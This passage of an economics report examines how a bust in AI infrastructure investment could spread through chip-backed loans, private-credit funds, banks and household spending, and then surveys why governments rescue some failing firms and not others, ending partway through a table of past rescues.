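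The market for used chips can be weak even without a bust. The second-hand price of the V100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2017, fell from about $215 to $50–60 in two years, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running AI models with discarded hardware. Data centres were retiring more V100s than buyers wanted. The chip was already old, so this is poor evidence for the price of newer ones, but it shows that ordinary upgrades can produce a surplus.

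Lenders also have few ways to insure themselves against falling chip prices. An airline can use futures contracts to fix the price of fuel months ahead. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that similar contracts for chips face serious obstacles because new models appear every 18 to 24 months, no standard unit captures a chip's performance, and one company, Nvidia, largely sets the price.

The design of chip loans makes the loop less automatic than in the example. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that lenders typically lend 70–80% of the equipment's value and set the amount mainly by checking that the borrower's cash flow will be at least 1.3 times its debt payments. The credit news service 9fin reported that CoreWeave attracted lenders partly by agreeing to repay a chip-backed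 loan in full over its life, so that they would not depend on the chips' value at the end. A fall in chip prices alone need not force such a borrower to sell, but it would matter if the borrower defaulted or needed a new loan.

### Withdrawal of funding

Refinancing risk is greatest when many loans fall due together. For example, a company might own equipment that will earn 100 over the next five years and owe ten lenders 7 each, all due this year. If the lenders refuse to renew, the company has to sell the equipment quickly, perhaps for only 60.

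The first eight lenders to demand repayment then get all of it, the ninth gets 4 and the tenth gets nothing. So even a lender who believes the company is sound has good reason to demand repayment first if it expects the others to demand theirs. The lenders could not have rushed to do this if the debts had instead fallen due over five years. Glasserman and Young note in *Contagion in Financial Networks* that before the 2008 crisis, large financial institutions had come to rely more on short-term funding, and some banks had extremely thin capital.

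A firm that raises cash early can also have to give up investments worth more than the cash it gets. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a bank that abandons an investment early recovers only part of its value. If it recovers half, it must give up an investment worth 20 to raise 10.

*Covenants*, the conditions a borrower agrees to keep during a loan, can make a company need cash sooner. A contract might require a company's cash flow to stay at least 1.2 times its debt payments. Suppose the company takes in 13 a year after running costs and owes its lenders 10 a year. If it loses a customer worth 2 a year, it can still pay the 10, but its ratio falls to 1.1. The lender may then be able to charge more, stop payments to shareholders or demand the whole loan back. Under other lenders' contracts, the breach often counts as a default on their loans too.

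Covenants let lenders act while the company still has something to save. A single lender will often wait if it expects to recover more that way. Dozens of lenders have a harder time agreeing, and some may be short of cash themselves.

Funds that make private loans face a similar problem with their own investors. A fund may lend for five years but let investors withdraw every three months. To avoid selling loans in a hurry, these funds commonly limit total withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's value each quarter. If investors ask for 15%, each gets a third of what they requested and waits for the rest.

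These limits protect the fund's borrowers from a fire sale, but an investor who needs the money may sell other assets instead, and one who expects a limit may ask to withdraw more money, and sooner. The fund will probably also make fewer new loans, which hurts any company that was counting on one to repay an old loan. Funds whose investors cannot withdraw until the loans have been repaid avoid most of this risk.

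Lenders tend to cut lending further when they do not know who has lost money. In Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025), Vinay Nair, head of the financial technology firm TIFIN, described how lenders were dividing up data-centre debt and selling it on. "I don't think we totally understand all the ripple effects," he said. Selling the debt spreads the losses among more investors, but also makes it harder to tell which of them are safe to lend to.

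A loan also loses value as soon as investors think the borrower is less likely to repay, which can make the loan's owner look weaker long before anyone defaults. Glasserman and Young think these markdowns spread trouble more than defaults do. They cite an estimate by international banking supervisors that markdowns caused about two-thirds of banks' losses from their trading partners' credit problems in the 2007–2009 crisis, and defaults about a third.

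### Dependence on the same demand

Spending by a few hyperscalers supports companies that have no financial links with each other. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) lists makers of chips, memory, networking and power equipment, as well as construction companies and data centre owners. If the hyperscalers spent less, all of these companies would lose revenue, even if they had all paid their debts.

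Orders for equipment can fall while customers' use of it is still growing. Suppose customers need 100 units of computing capacity, and their needs grow by 50% in a year. Data centres buy 50 more units. If growth slows to 20% the next year, needs rise from 150 to 180 and data centres buy only 30. Use has grown, but orders have dropped by 40%, and a supplier that borrowed to expand may be unable to repay. (Replacing worn-out equipment would soften the fall.)

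Jorion and Zhang simulated the effects of shared economic conditions and direct contagion on 100 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default. In the worst outcome out of a thousand, about five would default if their fortunes were completely independent. With a moderate dependence on the same economic conditions, the number rose to 23. It reached 29 when each default also made three creditors slightly more likely to fail, and 65 when it affected ten creditors. Shared conditions therefore added more defaults than contagion did, unless each failure affected many other firms.

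Lenders who think they have spread their risk may still depend on a few of their borrowers' customers. Nishball and colleagues report that CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, when its unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. The lenders were in effect relying on Meta's ability to pay. A fund that makes such loans to ten providers, all with contracts from the same customer, mostly has one large exposure to that customer.

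### One lab's missed payments, followed through the chain

In a hypothetical example, an AI lab pays a specialist provider 30 a year to rent computing power. The provider takes in another 10 from smaller customers and spends 10 on running costs, which leaves 30. It still owes 70 on its chips and must repay about 23 a year for three years (ignoring interest). Its cash flow is therefore 1.3 times its debt payments, enough to satisfy a typical lender.

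The lab's sales then disappoint, and it pays only half its rent. It could pay in full if it had enough cash to cover a bad year or if investors bought new shares. Its existing shareholders' stakes would still lose value, but the provider would get its rent and the losses would spread no further.

Without that money, the provider has 15 a year to cover debt payments of 23. A cash reserve of 12 would fill the gap for 18 months, which might be long enough to find another customer. A longer loan, repaid over five years, would also help by lowering the payments to 14 a year, which the provider could still cover, but the lender would take more risk on the chips' resale value.

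A provider with neither a reserve nor a longer loan defaults. The lender seizes the chips, which would normally sell for 45 but now fetch 30 because other lenders are selling too. The lender loses 40 of the 70 it was owed, and the effect on others depends on how it raised its own money. If it is a fund with 500 in loans, financed entirely by investors who cannot withdraw early, those investors lose 8% and nobody else loses anything. An insurer that owes most of its payments decades from now could rent out the chips instead of selling them, if it has enough capital to bear the loss.

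A lender that borrowed 465 of its 500, mostly for short periods, has only 35 of its own and fails. Its creditors lose at least 5. Companies that relied on it for loans, including those with no connection to AI, have to find another lender.

The chip maker may have lost nothing on the original sale, because the provider paid for the chips with the loan. But it loses the provider's next order, and the seized chips compete with its new ones. If it has large profits and little debt, its shareholders bear the loss and it keeps operating. If it guaranteed the provider's loan, as some AI suppliers have done for their customers, it also owes the lender 40 while its sales are falling. It then orders less from its own suppliers, and those that borrowed to expand may default next.

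A large lab usually rents from several providers, so its failure could leave them all short of cash in the same month. The companies best equipped to run the seized chips would then be trying to sell their own. The seized chips might not fetch even 30 unless a hyperscaler still had the cash, power and customers to use them.

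## How large the losses from an AI bust could be, and who would bear them

Published estimates of the losses from an AI bust vary widely, from $60 billion to $35 trillion, mainly because they measure different things. The lowest figure covers loans that borrowers would never repay, and the highest covers the fall in the market value of shares. Other estimates measure lost output, which would also hurt people who own no shares and have made no loans.

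In each exercise, economists assumed a shock and worked out what would follow, so none of the results is a forecast. Hepp's article for Chicago Booth assumes a severe repricing of AI debt. In a January 2026 report summarised by ThinkAdvisor (2026), the rating agency Moody's assumed a 40% fall in the valuations of AI-related companies. Gita Gopinath, formerly second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), asked in *The Economist* in October 2025 what a share crash as large as the dot-com bust would cost.

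The IMF published a mild scenario in October 2025 and repeated it in January 2026 (IMF, 2026). A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), describes a severe scenario that the IMF published in October 2026.

| Exercise | Shock assumed | How the damage spreads | Estimated loss | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepp, 2026 | Severe repricing of AI debt | Falling collateral values, weaker tenants, failed refinancing | $10–14 trillion off AI-linked shares; $60–140 billion of credit losses | Leases that have not begun, suppliers' guarantees, effects on GDP |
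| Moody's, January 2026 | 40% fall in AI valuations | Private credit, pension funds, insurers, consumer spending | No total | The size of each loss |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Share crash on the dot-com scale | Household wealth and spending | Over $20 trillion for American households and $15 trillion for foreign investors; about 2 points off US growth | Cuts in investment |
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares | Tighter credit | 0.4% off global growth | A sharp fall in technology investment |
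| IMF, October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint, and investors lose confidence | US investment, Asian exports, share prices, the dollar | Up to 1.3 points off global growth in 2028 | How likely it is |

The IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). If growth in 2028 would otherwise be similar, losing 1.3 percentage points would reduce it to about 1.8%. Global growth has fallen below 2% in only a few years since 1970, including 2009 and 2020.

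The IMF's second figure is three times its first, but the 2025 scenario assumed a much milder shock, so the two figures do not show how much its view of the danger changed. In October 2026 the IMF also published two scenarios with better outcomes. In one, AI raises productivity quickly, and in the other the gains come later because chip makers cannot keep up with demand.

### Why shareholders would lose much more than lenders

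Hepp's estimates imply only about $1 of credit losses for every $100 that shareholders lose, because most of the market value in the AI boom belongs to companies with little debt relative to their value. If a chip maker worth 100 owes 10 and its value falls by 40, its shareholders lose all 40, because the remaining 60 still covers the debt. If a data-centre developer worth 100 owes 80, the same fall costs its shareholders 20 and its lenders 20.

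The credit losses in Hepp's analysis are still large compared with the debt itself, at between 6% and 13% of the roughly $1.07 trillion in its five layers. About half of that debt is hyperscalers' bonds. If the hyperscalers repaid in full, lenders to the other borrowers would lose between 11% and 26% of what they had lent.

In the railroad defaults of 1873 to 1875, lenders to American companies lost roughly 18% of the value of the whole bond market. The same loss rate on the AI debt would come to about $190 billion, well above the top of Hepp's range, but losses that large would have to include some on the hyperscalers' bonds.

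The possible losses also grow with the debt. The consultancy Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* considers a scenario in which borrowing pays for half of a projected $6 trillion of AI capital spending by 2030. Lenders would lose between $170 billion and $390 billion of that $3 trillion at the loss rates implied by Hepp's figures. The rates could be higher, because more of the new borrowing may come from companies weaker than Meta or Microsoft.

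Equipment could also lose its value early even if demand did not fall. Suppose that two-thirds of what the five hyperscalers spent in 2025 and 2026 went on equipment, and that this equipment lasts three years instead of six. By the end of 2026, their accounts would overstate its value by about $110 billion. The five companies took in almost five times that amount from their operations in nine months, so their shareholders would bear the loss. A specialist compute provider that had borrowed most of the price of its chips would not have enough money coming in to absorb such a loss, so its lenders would share it.

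### Who owns the shares and the loans

Many people who would lose money never chose to invest in AI. Slok (2026), in a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, reports that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, make up more than 40% of its value, mostly because of AI. Funds that copy an index now hold most of the money in American share funds. If the share prices of those ten companies fell by 40%, as in Moody's scenario, and all other shares kept their price, someone saving in an S&P 500 fund would lose about 16%.

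Georgieva (2026), who heads the IMF, writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. She also warns that losses could spread around the world because foreigners own so many AI assets. Foreign investors would bear about $15 trillion of the $35 trillion in losses, according to Gopinath's figures.

The riskiest loans have a narrower group of owners. Hepp expects the permanent credit losses to fall first on private-credit funds and funds that specialise in AI infrastructure. Pension plans and university endowments provide most of the money in those funds. Insurers owned by private-equity firms would also lose money, as would, to a lesser extent, shareholders in business-development companies (American funds that lend to businesses). Traditional insurers mostly hold safer classes of debt. Its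 market price could fall a long way, but they could still get most of their money back.

Banks are usually among the first creditors to be repaid, but their exposure is growing. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that large banks' lending commitments to AI-adjacent industries rose from about $250 billion in 2015 to about $450 billion in late 2025. Loans already drawn average 9% of a bank's core capital, which absorbs its losses. Including unused credit lines raises the figure to about 25%.

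Unused credit lines matter because a company in trouble will often borrow all it can before it stops paying. If a bank lost 30% of what these borrowers owed, it would lose 2.7% of its core capital on their current loans, but 7.5% if the borrowers first drew all their available credit. Most banks could survive either loss. However, a count of lending to AI-adjacent industries would normally leave out bank loans to private-credit funds, because those funds are financial firms. Moody's identified such loans as a way for AI losses to reach banks that rarely lend to AI start-ups directly.

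Some companies could gain from a bust. Moody's expected Microsoft and Alphabet to suffer little damage to their credit and to be able to buy AI start-ups cheaply.

### What the losses would do to output

People spend less when a fall in share prices makes them feel poorer, even though the fall destroys no factories or data centres. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 that American households cut their yearly spending by about 3.2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If American households bore 70% of Hepp's $10–14 trillion loss and foreigners bore the rest, the households would spend between $220 billion and $310 billion less a year, or 0.7% to 1% of America's roughly $32 trillion GDP.

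The same arithmetic on Gopinath's $20 trillion gives 2%, which matches her own estimate. Both estimates could be too high for a crash that comes soon after a steep rise. Chip shares rose steeply until October 2026, and households had probably spent little of that gain before it began to disappear. Even so, a cut in American spending would affect other countries. Wattret (2025), an economist at S&P Global, notes that American consumers account for nearly 20% of world GDP, so a 1% cut in their spending would by itself reduce world demand by about 0.2%.

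The end of data-centre construction would add to these losses. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网, an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year. Halving that spending would remove purchases worth 1.8% of GDP, but American companies buy many of their chips and servers abroad. If imports make up 60% of the total, American output would fall by about 0.7%. The same calculation using the $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 gives a fall of about 0.5%.

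The rest of the fall would hit foreign suppliers, mostly in Asia. South Korea's exports were more than 80% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth. Both countries would lose sales quickly if American companies stopped ordering, although contractors would still finish many half-built sites.

The effect of the credit losses depends on who bears them. An unpaid loan moves a loss from borrower to lender, and output falls only if the lender then lends less. A fund with no debts that loses $10 has $10 less to lend. A bank that holds $10 of capital for every $100 of loans may have to cut its lending by $100 after the same loss to restore that ratio, unless it can raise new capital.

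If funds without debt bore all $60–140 billion of the losses in Hepp's estimate, they would lend that much less. Output would fall by at most 0.2% to 0.4% of GDP, and by that much only if all the lost lending would have paid for goods and services produced in the United States. If banks bore all the losses and raised no capital, lending could shrink by $600 billion to $1.4 trillion, or 2% to 4% of GDP. The finding that the losses fall mostly outside banks therefore matters more than their exact size.

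| Effect | Main assumption | Fall in US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Lower household spending | Households lose $7–10 trillion and spend 3.2 cents less per dollar | 0.7–1% |
| Less data-centre construction | Spending halves; 60% of it went on imports | 0.5–0.7% |
| Less credit | Funds without debt lose $60–140 billion | 0.2–0.4% |

The losses total 1.4% to 2.1% of GDP, probably spread over two years or more. This estimate counts some losses twice, because part of the missing credit would have paid for data centres. It also leaves out the drop in spending by workers who lose their jobs, and any help from the government or the Federal Reserve. An economy that normally grows by about 2% a year would come close to a standstill or have a mild recession.

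Since the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, losses of this size would directly take 0.35% to 0.5% off global GDP, close to the IMF's mild scenario. A fall of 1.3 points would require heavy losses in other countries too, or a financial system that made the shock worse. Oliver Wyman thinks the cutbacks in AI investment and the fall in share prices could together cause a significant recession. That is possible, but the three effects are not large enough to cause one on their own.

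### What happened in 2026

Private-credit funds were the first to come under pressure. In February, the investment firm Blue Owl ended quarterly withdrawals from one of its funds for small investors and began selling loans to return their money. In March, investors in a large BlackRock fund asked to withdraw about 9% of its value, but the fund paid out only 5%. Investors were mostly worried about software companies whose products AI might replace, not about data centres. Private-credit funds had lent software companies more than $500 billion by the end of 2025, according to Chicago Booth.

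These cases therefore provide little evidence about the quality of AI infrastructure debt, but they show that the limits on withdrawals work as designed. The funds avoided a fire sale, but investors who wanted their money had to wait. Moody's had warned in January that the assets behind a fund's loans might lose substantial value before investors could withdraw their money.

In mid-October, worries about borrowing costs and AI labs' profits pushed down chip shares and the bonds of specialist compute providers such as CoreWeave. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed plans to list their shares, blaming market volatility.

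The Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Two weeks later, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week, according to Morningstar, before prices partly recovered. By early December, chip shares were more than a quarter below their October peak.

A loss of $4 trillion is 29% to 40% of the share losses in Hepp's stress test, although not every company in the index depends on AI. The financial system coped well with the loss. Some hedge funds made the falls steeper by selling to reduce their debts, but the Bank of England found that spillovers to other markets were limited.

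This is good evidence that shareholders can lose several trillion dollars without a financial crisis. It provides much less evidence about construction or credit, because Amazon and Alphabet were still planning to spend more in 2027. Share prices also recovered part of their losses within days, so households had little time to change their habits and lenders had little reason to revalue their loans. The Bank of England warned in the same report that growing links between AI companies and their lenders made stress more likely to spread.

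### The case that losses would be slow and contained

Hepp thinks a bust in AI credit would probably be a series of separate disappointments. A developer would struggle to refinance a loan, a fund would raise less than it had hoped, and a provider would renegotiate its debts in private. Many AI lenders have little short-term funding, so they could not face a run. Private loans rarely trade, and the funds that hold them revalue them only periodically, so investors would learn of their losses over several years. A credit loss of $140 billion spread evenly over five years would be $28 billion a year.

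The largest companies could also keep paying. Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* found that the eight largest American technology companies had balance-sheet debts consistent with their high credit ratings, although they had signed more than $1 trillion of commitments that were not yet on their balance sheets. Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer of Moody's, said the big hyperscalers had entered the boom with plenty of cash. Their cash also matters to data centre developers' lenders, because a hyperscaler that keeps paying its rent protects the developer.

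European banks appear strong enough to absorb their share of the losses. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concluded that a fall in AI-related assets would not materially hurt euro-area banks through their own holdings. The banks had ample capital and good profits. In the telecom bust, the closest precedent for this outcome, bondholders lost heavily in 2001 and 2002 but very few banks failed.

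### Why that case may be too comforting

Recognizing losses slowly can help lenders survive, but it can also hide which of them are in trouble. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 circular deals between AI companies since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If customers paid only half of what they promised, there would be $700 billion to support $650 billion of debt, before interest or running costs. A problem at one large customer would therefore weaken many loans at once.

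Private lenders may not be as patient as Hepp expects. Pension funds and insurers have put more money into assets that are hard to sell, and they rely increasingly on the same asset managers, so several might try to sell at once. Some private-credit funds have promised to lend more whenever their borrowers ask. In a bust, many borrowers would ask at the same time, just as the funds' investors wanted their money back. The funds would then have less to lend to other companies, including sound ones with no connection to AI.

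Banks could take losses through these funds even if their direct AI lending is modest. In the IMF's latest test of a severe global downturn, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% in the test a year earlier. The test was not specific to AI, and banks as a whole remained resilient. But Vamvakidis and Wu write that the weaker banks are becoming more closely tied to funds and other non-bank lenders.

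Interest rates are another reason to expect a worse downturn than in 2001, when the Federal Reserve was free to cut them sharply. In 2026, war in the Middle East kept oil above $100 a barrel, inflation rose, and major central banks were raising rates. A central bank that is fighting inflation will hesitate to cut rates quickly to support the stock market.

Rising interest rates can also start a bust. For a share whose dividend grows by 5% a year, a rise from 10% to 11% in the return investors require lowers the price by 17%, even with no bad news about the company. Borrowers who have to refinance their loans would pay more interest at the same time.

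Governments now have less money to spend on a rescue or on supporting demand, because their debts have risen and government bond yields in several rich countries are near their highest for almost two decades. Vamvakidis and Wu conclude that policymakers have much less room to help after a shock than they used to. The ECB warns that euro-area governments have put off reducing their deficits for too long.

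Investors have usually bought government bonds when shares fell, which made it cheaper for governments to borrow in a crisis, but this has become less dependable. In April 2026, the IMF pointed out that shares and long-term government bonds had fallen together in Japan, the euro area, Britain and the United States. An AI bust could also cause both to fall, according to the Bank of England, because investors who had lost heavily on shares might have to sell government bonds to repay their debts. Traders told the Bank that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had already helped to push up French government bond yields in 2026, though British government bonds kept trading normally.

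An AI bust would also ease some of this pressure. The Bank of England thinks the boom's need for capital may be raising interest rates worldwide, so an end to construction could bring them down. Weaker spending would reduce inflation too, giving central banks more freedom to cut rates. But this relief would probably take many months, and a compute provider or fund that needed cash might have only weeks to find it.

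## Why governments rescue some failing firms and not others

A firm that needs cash within weeks may ask the government for it, and governments have rescued some such firms and let others fail. The United States guaranteed loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1979 but let WorldCom go bankrupt in 2002, though WorldCom was several times larger. These decisions also affect other firms, because their lenders adjust the risks they are willing to take in response.

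Some public help, such as deposit insurance, causes little controversy. When an American bank fails, a government insurance fund repays each depositor up to $250,000, but banks pay for that insurance in advance and accept regulation in return. Casey and Posner (2016), in *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, use "bailout" only for help that lets a firm short of cash pay its creditors when no existing scheme entitles it to the money.

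### Why a promise not to rescue is hard to keep

The *commitment problem* is that a government can have good reason to break a sincere promise never to rescue a firm. Suppose a government makes this promise because firms that expect no help take fewer risks. The firm fails anyway, owing 80, and other businesses will suffer damage of 120 if its creditors go unpaid. Refusing to pay cannot undo the risks the firm has already taken, so the officials who made the promise now have good reason to pay the 80. Refusing would make other firms more careful, but that benefit would come years later and nobody could measure it.

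American policy towards securities firms changed between 1990 and 2008. In 1990, the government let the securities firm Drexel Burnham Lambert fail. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the authorities would probably refuse to rescue even the largest securities firm (Block 1992, *Overt and Covert Bailouts*). In March 2008, under a different chairman, the Federal Reserve lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns, a securities firm that was about to collapse.

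On September 29, 2008, two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the House of Representatives voted down a plan to rescue the banks. Share prices fell steeply, and on October 3 Congress approved up to $700 billion for what became the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, write that the market's reaction wore down some of the resistance. The objections to the plan were as good as before, but rejecting it now looked much more expensive.

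A law against bailouts could not guarantee an end to them, because Congress can override its own earlier laws. Congress promised to end bailouts in the preamble to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but a former Treasury secretary later admitted that the act would not do so. Casey and Posner think a ban would be unwise in any case, since no legislature can foresee every crisis. They argue that the government should spend $5 billion if doing so would prevent $100 billion in losses to society. That comparison is right for a single crisis, but a full account must also include the risks that other firms take after seeing the rescue.

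Clear rules would help officials decide under pressure, but Block points out that firms could also use them to work out how much risk they could take at public expense. Many American savings and loan associations, which mainly made mortgage loans, kept taking risks in the 1980s when their industry was already in trouble. Block says they arguably did so because they assumed the government would have to pay. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

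### How an expected rescue pays for a bad project

Suppose a project costs 100 and is equally likely to return 180 or nothing. Its average return is 90, which is 10 less than it costs, so nobody should build it. If the owners tried to borrow the full 100, the lenders would be repaid only half the time. To break even (ignoring interest), they would need a repayment of 200, which is more than the project can ever earn, so they refuse to lend.

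Now suppose the lenders expect the government to give them 80 if the project fails. They can break even by charging 120, because the average of 120 and 80 is 100. The owners keep 60 if the project succeeds and lose nothing if it fails, so they gain 30 on average. Taxpayers lose an average of 40, of which 30 goes to the owners and 10 covers the project's own loss. The lenders receive the public money, but competition between them passes the benefit to the owners as a cheaper loan.

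The lenders do not have to be certain of a rescue. The table shows what happens at different levels of confidence.

| Chance of a rescue after failure, as lenders see it | Repayment they need | Owners' average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | None, as nobody will lend |
| 25% | 180 | 0 |
| 50% | 160 | 10 |
| 100% | 120 | 30 |

If lenders think a rescue is more than 25% likely, the owners can profit from a project that wastes money. To prevent this, a government must convince lenders that it would refuse at least three times out of four, and a history of occasional refusals may not be enough to do so.

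The Hungarian economist János Kornai described the same behaviour in socialist economies and called it the *soft budget constraint*. State-owned factories that lost money could usually get subsidies, tax relief or easy credit, so their managers had little reason to control costs and always wanted to invest more. In Kornai's account, managers waste money because they expect help, so a factory can be wasteful even in a year when it receives none.

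Kornai put much of the blame on a state that treated its factories as a parent treats children. In 1995, Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed that a funder who cares only about money can also end up rescuing a failing project. Suppose a funder has already spent 100 on a project and learns that another 30 will bring in 40. Paying the 30 leaves it 10 better off than stopping, though it would not have agreed at the start to spend 130 for a return of 40. Managers who foresee this can begin projects they know will need more money.

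### Why firms may prefer to fail together

A government can more easily refuse to help one failing bank than ten. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) explains this with a model. When a single bank fails, a healthy one can buy it and run it well. When most banks fail at once, the only buyers are outsiders who would run them badly, so the government may prefer a rescue.

Banks that understand this have a reason to take the same risks as each other. Suppose two banks each have an even chance of failing. If only one fails, the survivor buys it cheaply and gains 4. If both fail, the government rescues both, which is worth 10 to each bank's owners. Banks that lend to unrelated industries fail together a quarter of the time, and each is the sole survivor another quarter of the time, so rescues and purchases are worth an average of 3.5 to each bank's owners. Banks that lend to the same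 industry succeed or fail together, so each bank's owners gain 10 half the time, for an average of 5.

The government can weaken this incentive by taking a large part of the owners' shares in return for its help. If that makes a rescue worth only 3 to the owners, they do better by lending to different industries (1.75 against 1.5). But owners with a very small stake have little reason to run a bank well afterwards, so Acharya and Yorulmazer conclude that this remedy has limits.

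In their model, small banks have the strongest reason to copy others. A large bank can buy a small one that fails, but a small bank usually cannot buy a large one. The small bank is also more likely to receive help if it fails when the large one does. They cite a study of American lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, in which regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large banks. This is consistent with the model but does not confirm it, because the regional banks may also have assumed that the large ones knew more.

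Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on healthy banks to buy failed ones. Their argument depends on help that a government cannot target precisely, such as a cut in interest rates. Part of the cost of a cut is fixed, however many firms need it. Suppose this fixed cost is 50 and each failure the cut prevents would have caused damage of 10. The government will not act to save three firms, because that would prevent only 30 in damage, but it will act to save eight, because that would prevent 80.

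A firm that relies heavily on short-term debt while others stay cautious is likely to fail alone. If most firms rely on such debt, the government will probably help them all, and a cautious firm earns less profit than its rivals. Breaking up large banks would not solve the problem in this model, because ten small banks with the same total short-term debt as one large bank would need the same interest-rate cut.

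A later paper, *Let the Worst One Fail*, offers a partial answer. A government that cannot credibly refuse all help can still support the firms that performed best and close or merge those that performed worst. Each firm then has a reason to avoid coming last, even if everyone expects some rescue. For this to work, officials must be able to rank the firms during a crisis.

### Political connections

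These theories assume that officials weigh costs and benefits for the whole economy. Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006), in *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, tested whether firms with political connections get more help. They counted a listed company as connected if a top officer or large shareholder was a head of state, minister or member of parliament at the start of 1997. They also counted some whose officers or large shareholders were relatives or friends of such politicians.

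The study covers 450 politically connected firms in 35 countries. The researchers matched each with an unconnected firm of similar market value in the same industry and, where possible, the same country. Between 1997 and 2002, governments rescued 51 of the connected firms (11.3%) and 20 of the unconnected ones (4.4%). The two groups were about equally profitable in most years, which suggests that the connected firms were not rescued more often because they were in trouble more often. Among the rescued firms, the connected ones performed worse over the next two years.

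Rescues were much more common in countries that had borrowed from the IMF or the World Bank. After allowing for other differences, Faccio and colleagues estimated that governments in those countries would rescue 18.8% of politically connected firms and 9.2% of the others. In other countries, the estimates were 4.9% and 2.2%.

Malaysia and Thailand account for 28 of the 51 rescues of connected firms. Without those two countries, the raw rescue rates are 6.8% for connected firms and 3.9% for unconnected ones, a much narrower gap. Only ten of the connected firms were American, and one of them was rescued, so the study provides little evidence about the United States.

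TARP provides much better American evidence. Its largest part invested $205 billion in 707 financial institutions, and officials had to choose among many applicants. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, traced the applications of 537 listed firms that were eligible. About 80% applied, and connected firms were no more likely to do so than others. But their applications succeeded more often, even after the researchers allowed for the firms' size and financial health:

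- A firm with a director who had worked at the Treasury or a bank regulator was 9.1 percentage points more likely to win approval.
- A firm with its headquarters in the district of a member of the House finance committees was 6.3 points more likely to win approval.
- A typical increase in lobbying (one standard deviation) added 7.6 points, and a similar increase in campaign contributions added 5.0.

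Connected recipients did worse than others afterwards. Shares in the most connected 25% of recipients returned 1.4 percentage points less per quarter, relative to the market, than shares in the least connected 25%. One innocent explanation for why connections helped is that they gave officials better information about which banks were sound, but connected recipients should then have done better than the others.

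Duchin and Sosyura also checked connections that should not have mattered, such as links between directors and regulators that had ended before the programme began. These had little effect, so a hidden quality of connected firms is less likely to explain the result. *The politics of bailouts* (2021) finds that among banks that received TARP money, those that lobbied, donated or had connected executives got better terms.

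*Politics and Finance* (Akey, Gupta and Lewellen, 2025), a research review, lists bailouts among the benefits that companies gain from political ties. The TARP evidence concerns which banks got help once the programme existed, so it cannot explain why Congress created it. Duchin and Sosyura also left out the largest banks, whose failure would have done the most damage.

### Overt and covert bailouts

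In a 1992 article, Block distinguished overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees, from covert ones, such as tax breaks and looser rules. In 1981, for example, Congress gave struggling steel companies more time to meet clean-air rules. American competition policy can also allow an otherwise illegal merger if one of the companies is failing and has no better buyer.

Covert help can cost the public as much as a payment would. A government that wants to give a carmaker 50 could pay it from the budget, or it could restrict imports so that the company can charge 5 more for each of the 10 cars it sells. The company receives 50 either way, but with import restrictions its customers pay, and other carmakers can raise their prices too.

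Chrysler received both kinds of help. Besides its loan guarantees, it gained $68.3 million between 1981 and 1983 under a temporary rule that let loss-making companies sell tax deductions they could not use. From 1981, Japan limited its car exports to the United States under American pressure, which raised car prices for American buyers. Chrysler had also asked for extra time to meet environmental rules, but did not get special treatment.

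Block's later research, summarised in Washington University in St. Louis' *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts*, found similar help after the 2008 crisis, including generous interpretations of tax rules. General Motors (GM) probably gained the most from one of these. A company that changes owners normally loses much of its right to use past losses to reduce future taxes. The Treasury decided that its purchase of GM would not count as a change of ownership, which saved the company more than $10 billion in potential tax. Published figures for the cost of the GM rescue usually leave out this tax saving.

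Even an overt bailout can look cheaper than it was. The government guaranteed $1.2 billion of Chrysler's debt, which Chrysler repaid seven years early, and made $311.1 million on warrants (rights to buy Chrysler shares at a fixed price). But assuming a 30% chance that Chrysler would fail and leave nothing for creditors, the guarantee's expected cost would have been $360 million, and the expected gain from the warrants only $218 million. Block counts such rescues as bailouts even when they make money, because taxpayers took a risk that ordinary lenders had refused.

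### Four rescues and two refusals

The table compares six well-known decisions. The costs leave out covert help.

| Case | Main reason given | Terms | Direct public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed, 1971 | Jobs, and the survival of a major aircraft maker | Guarantee of up to $250 million in bank loans | None; about $30 million earned in fees |
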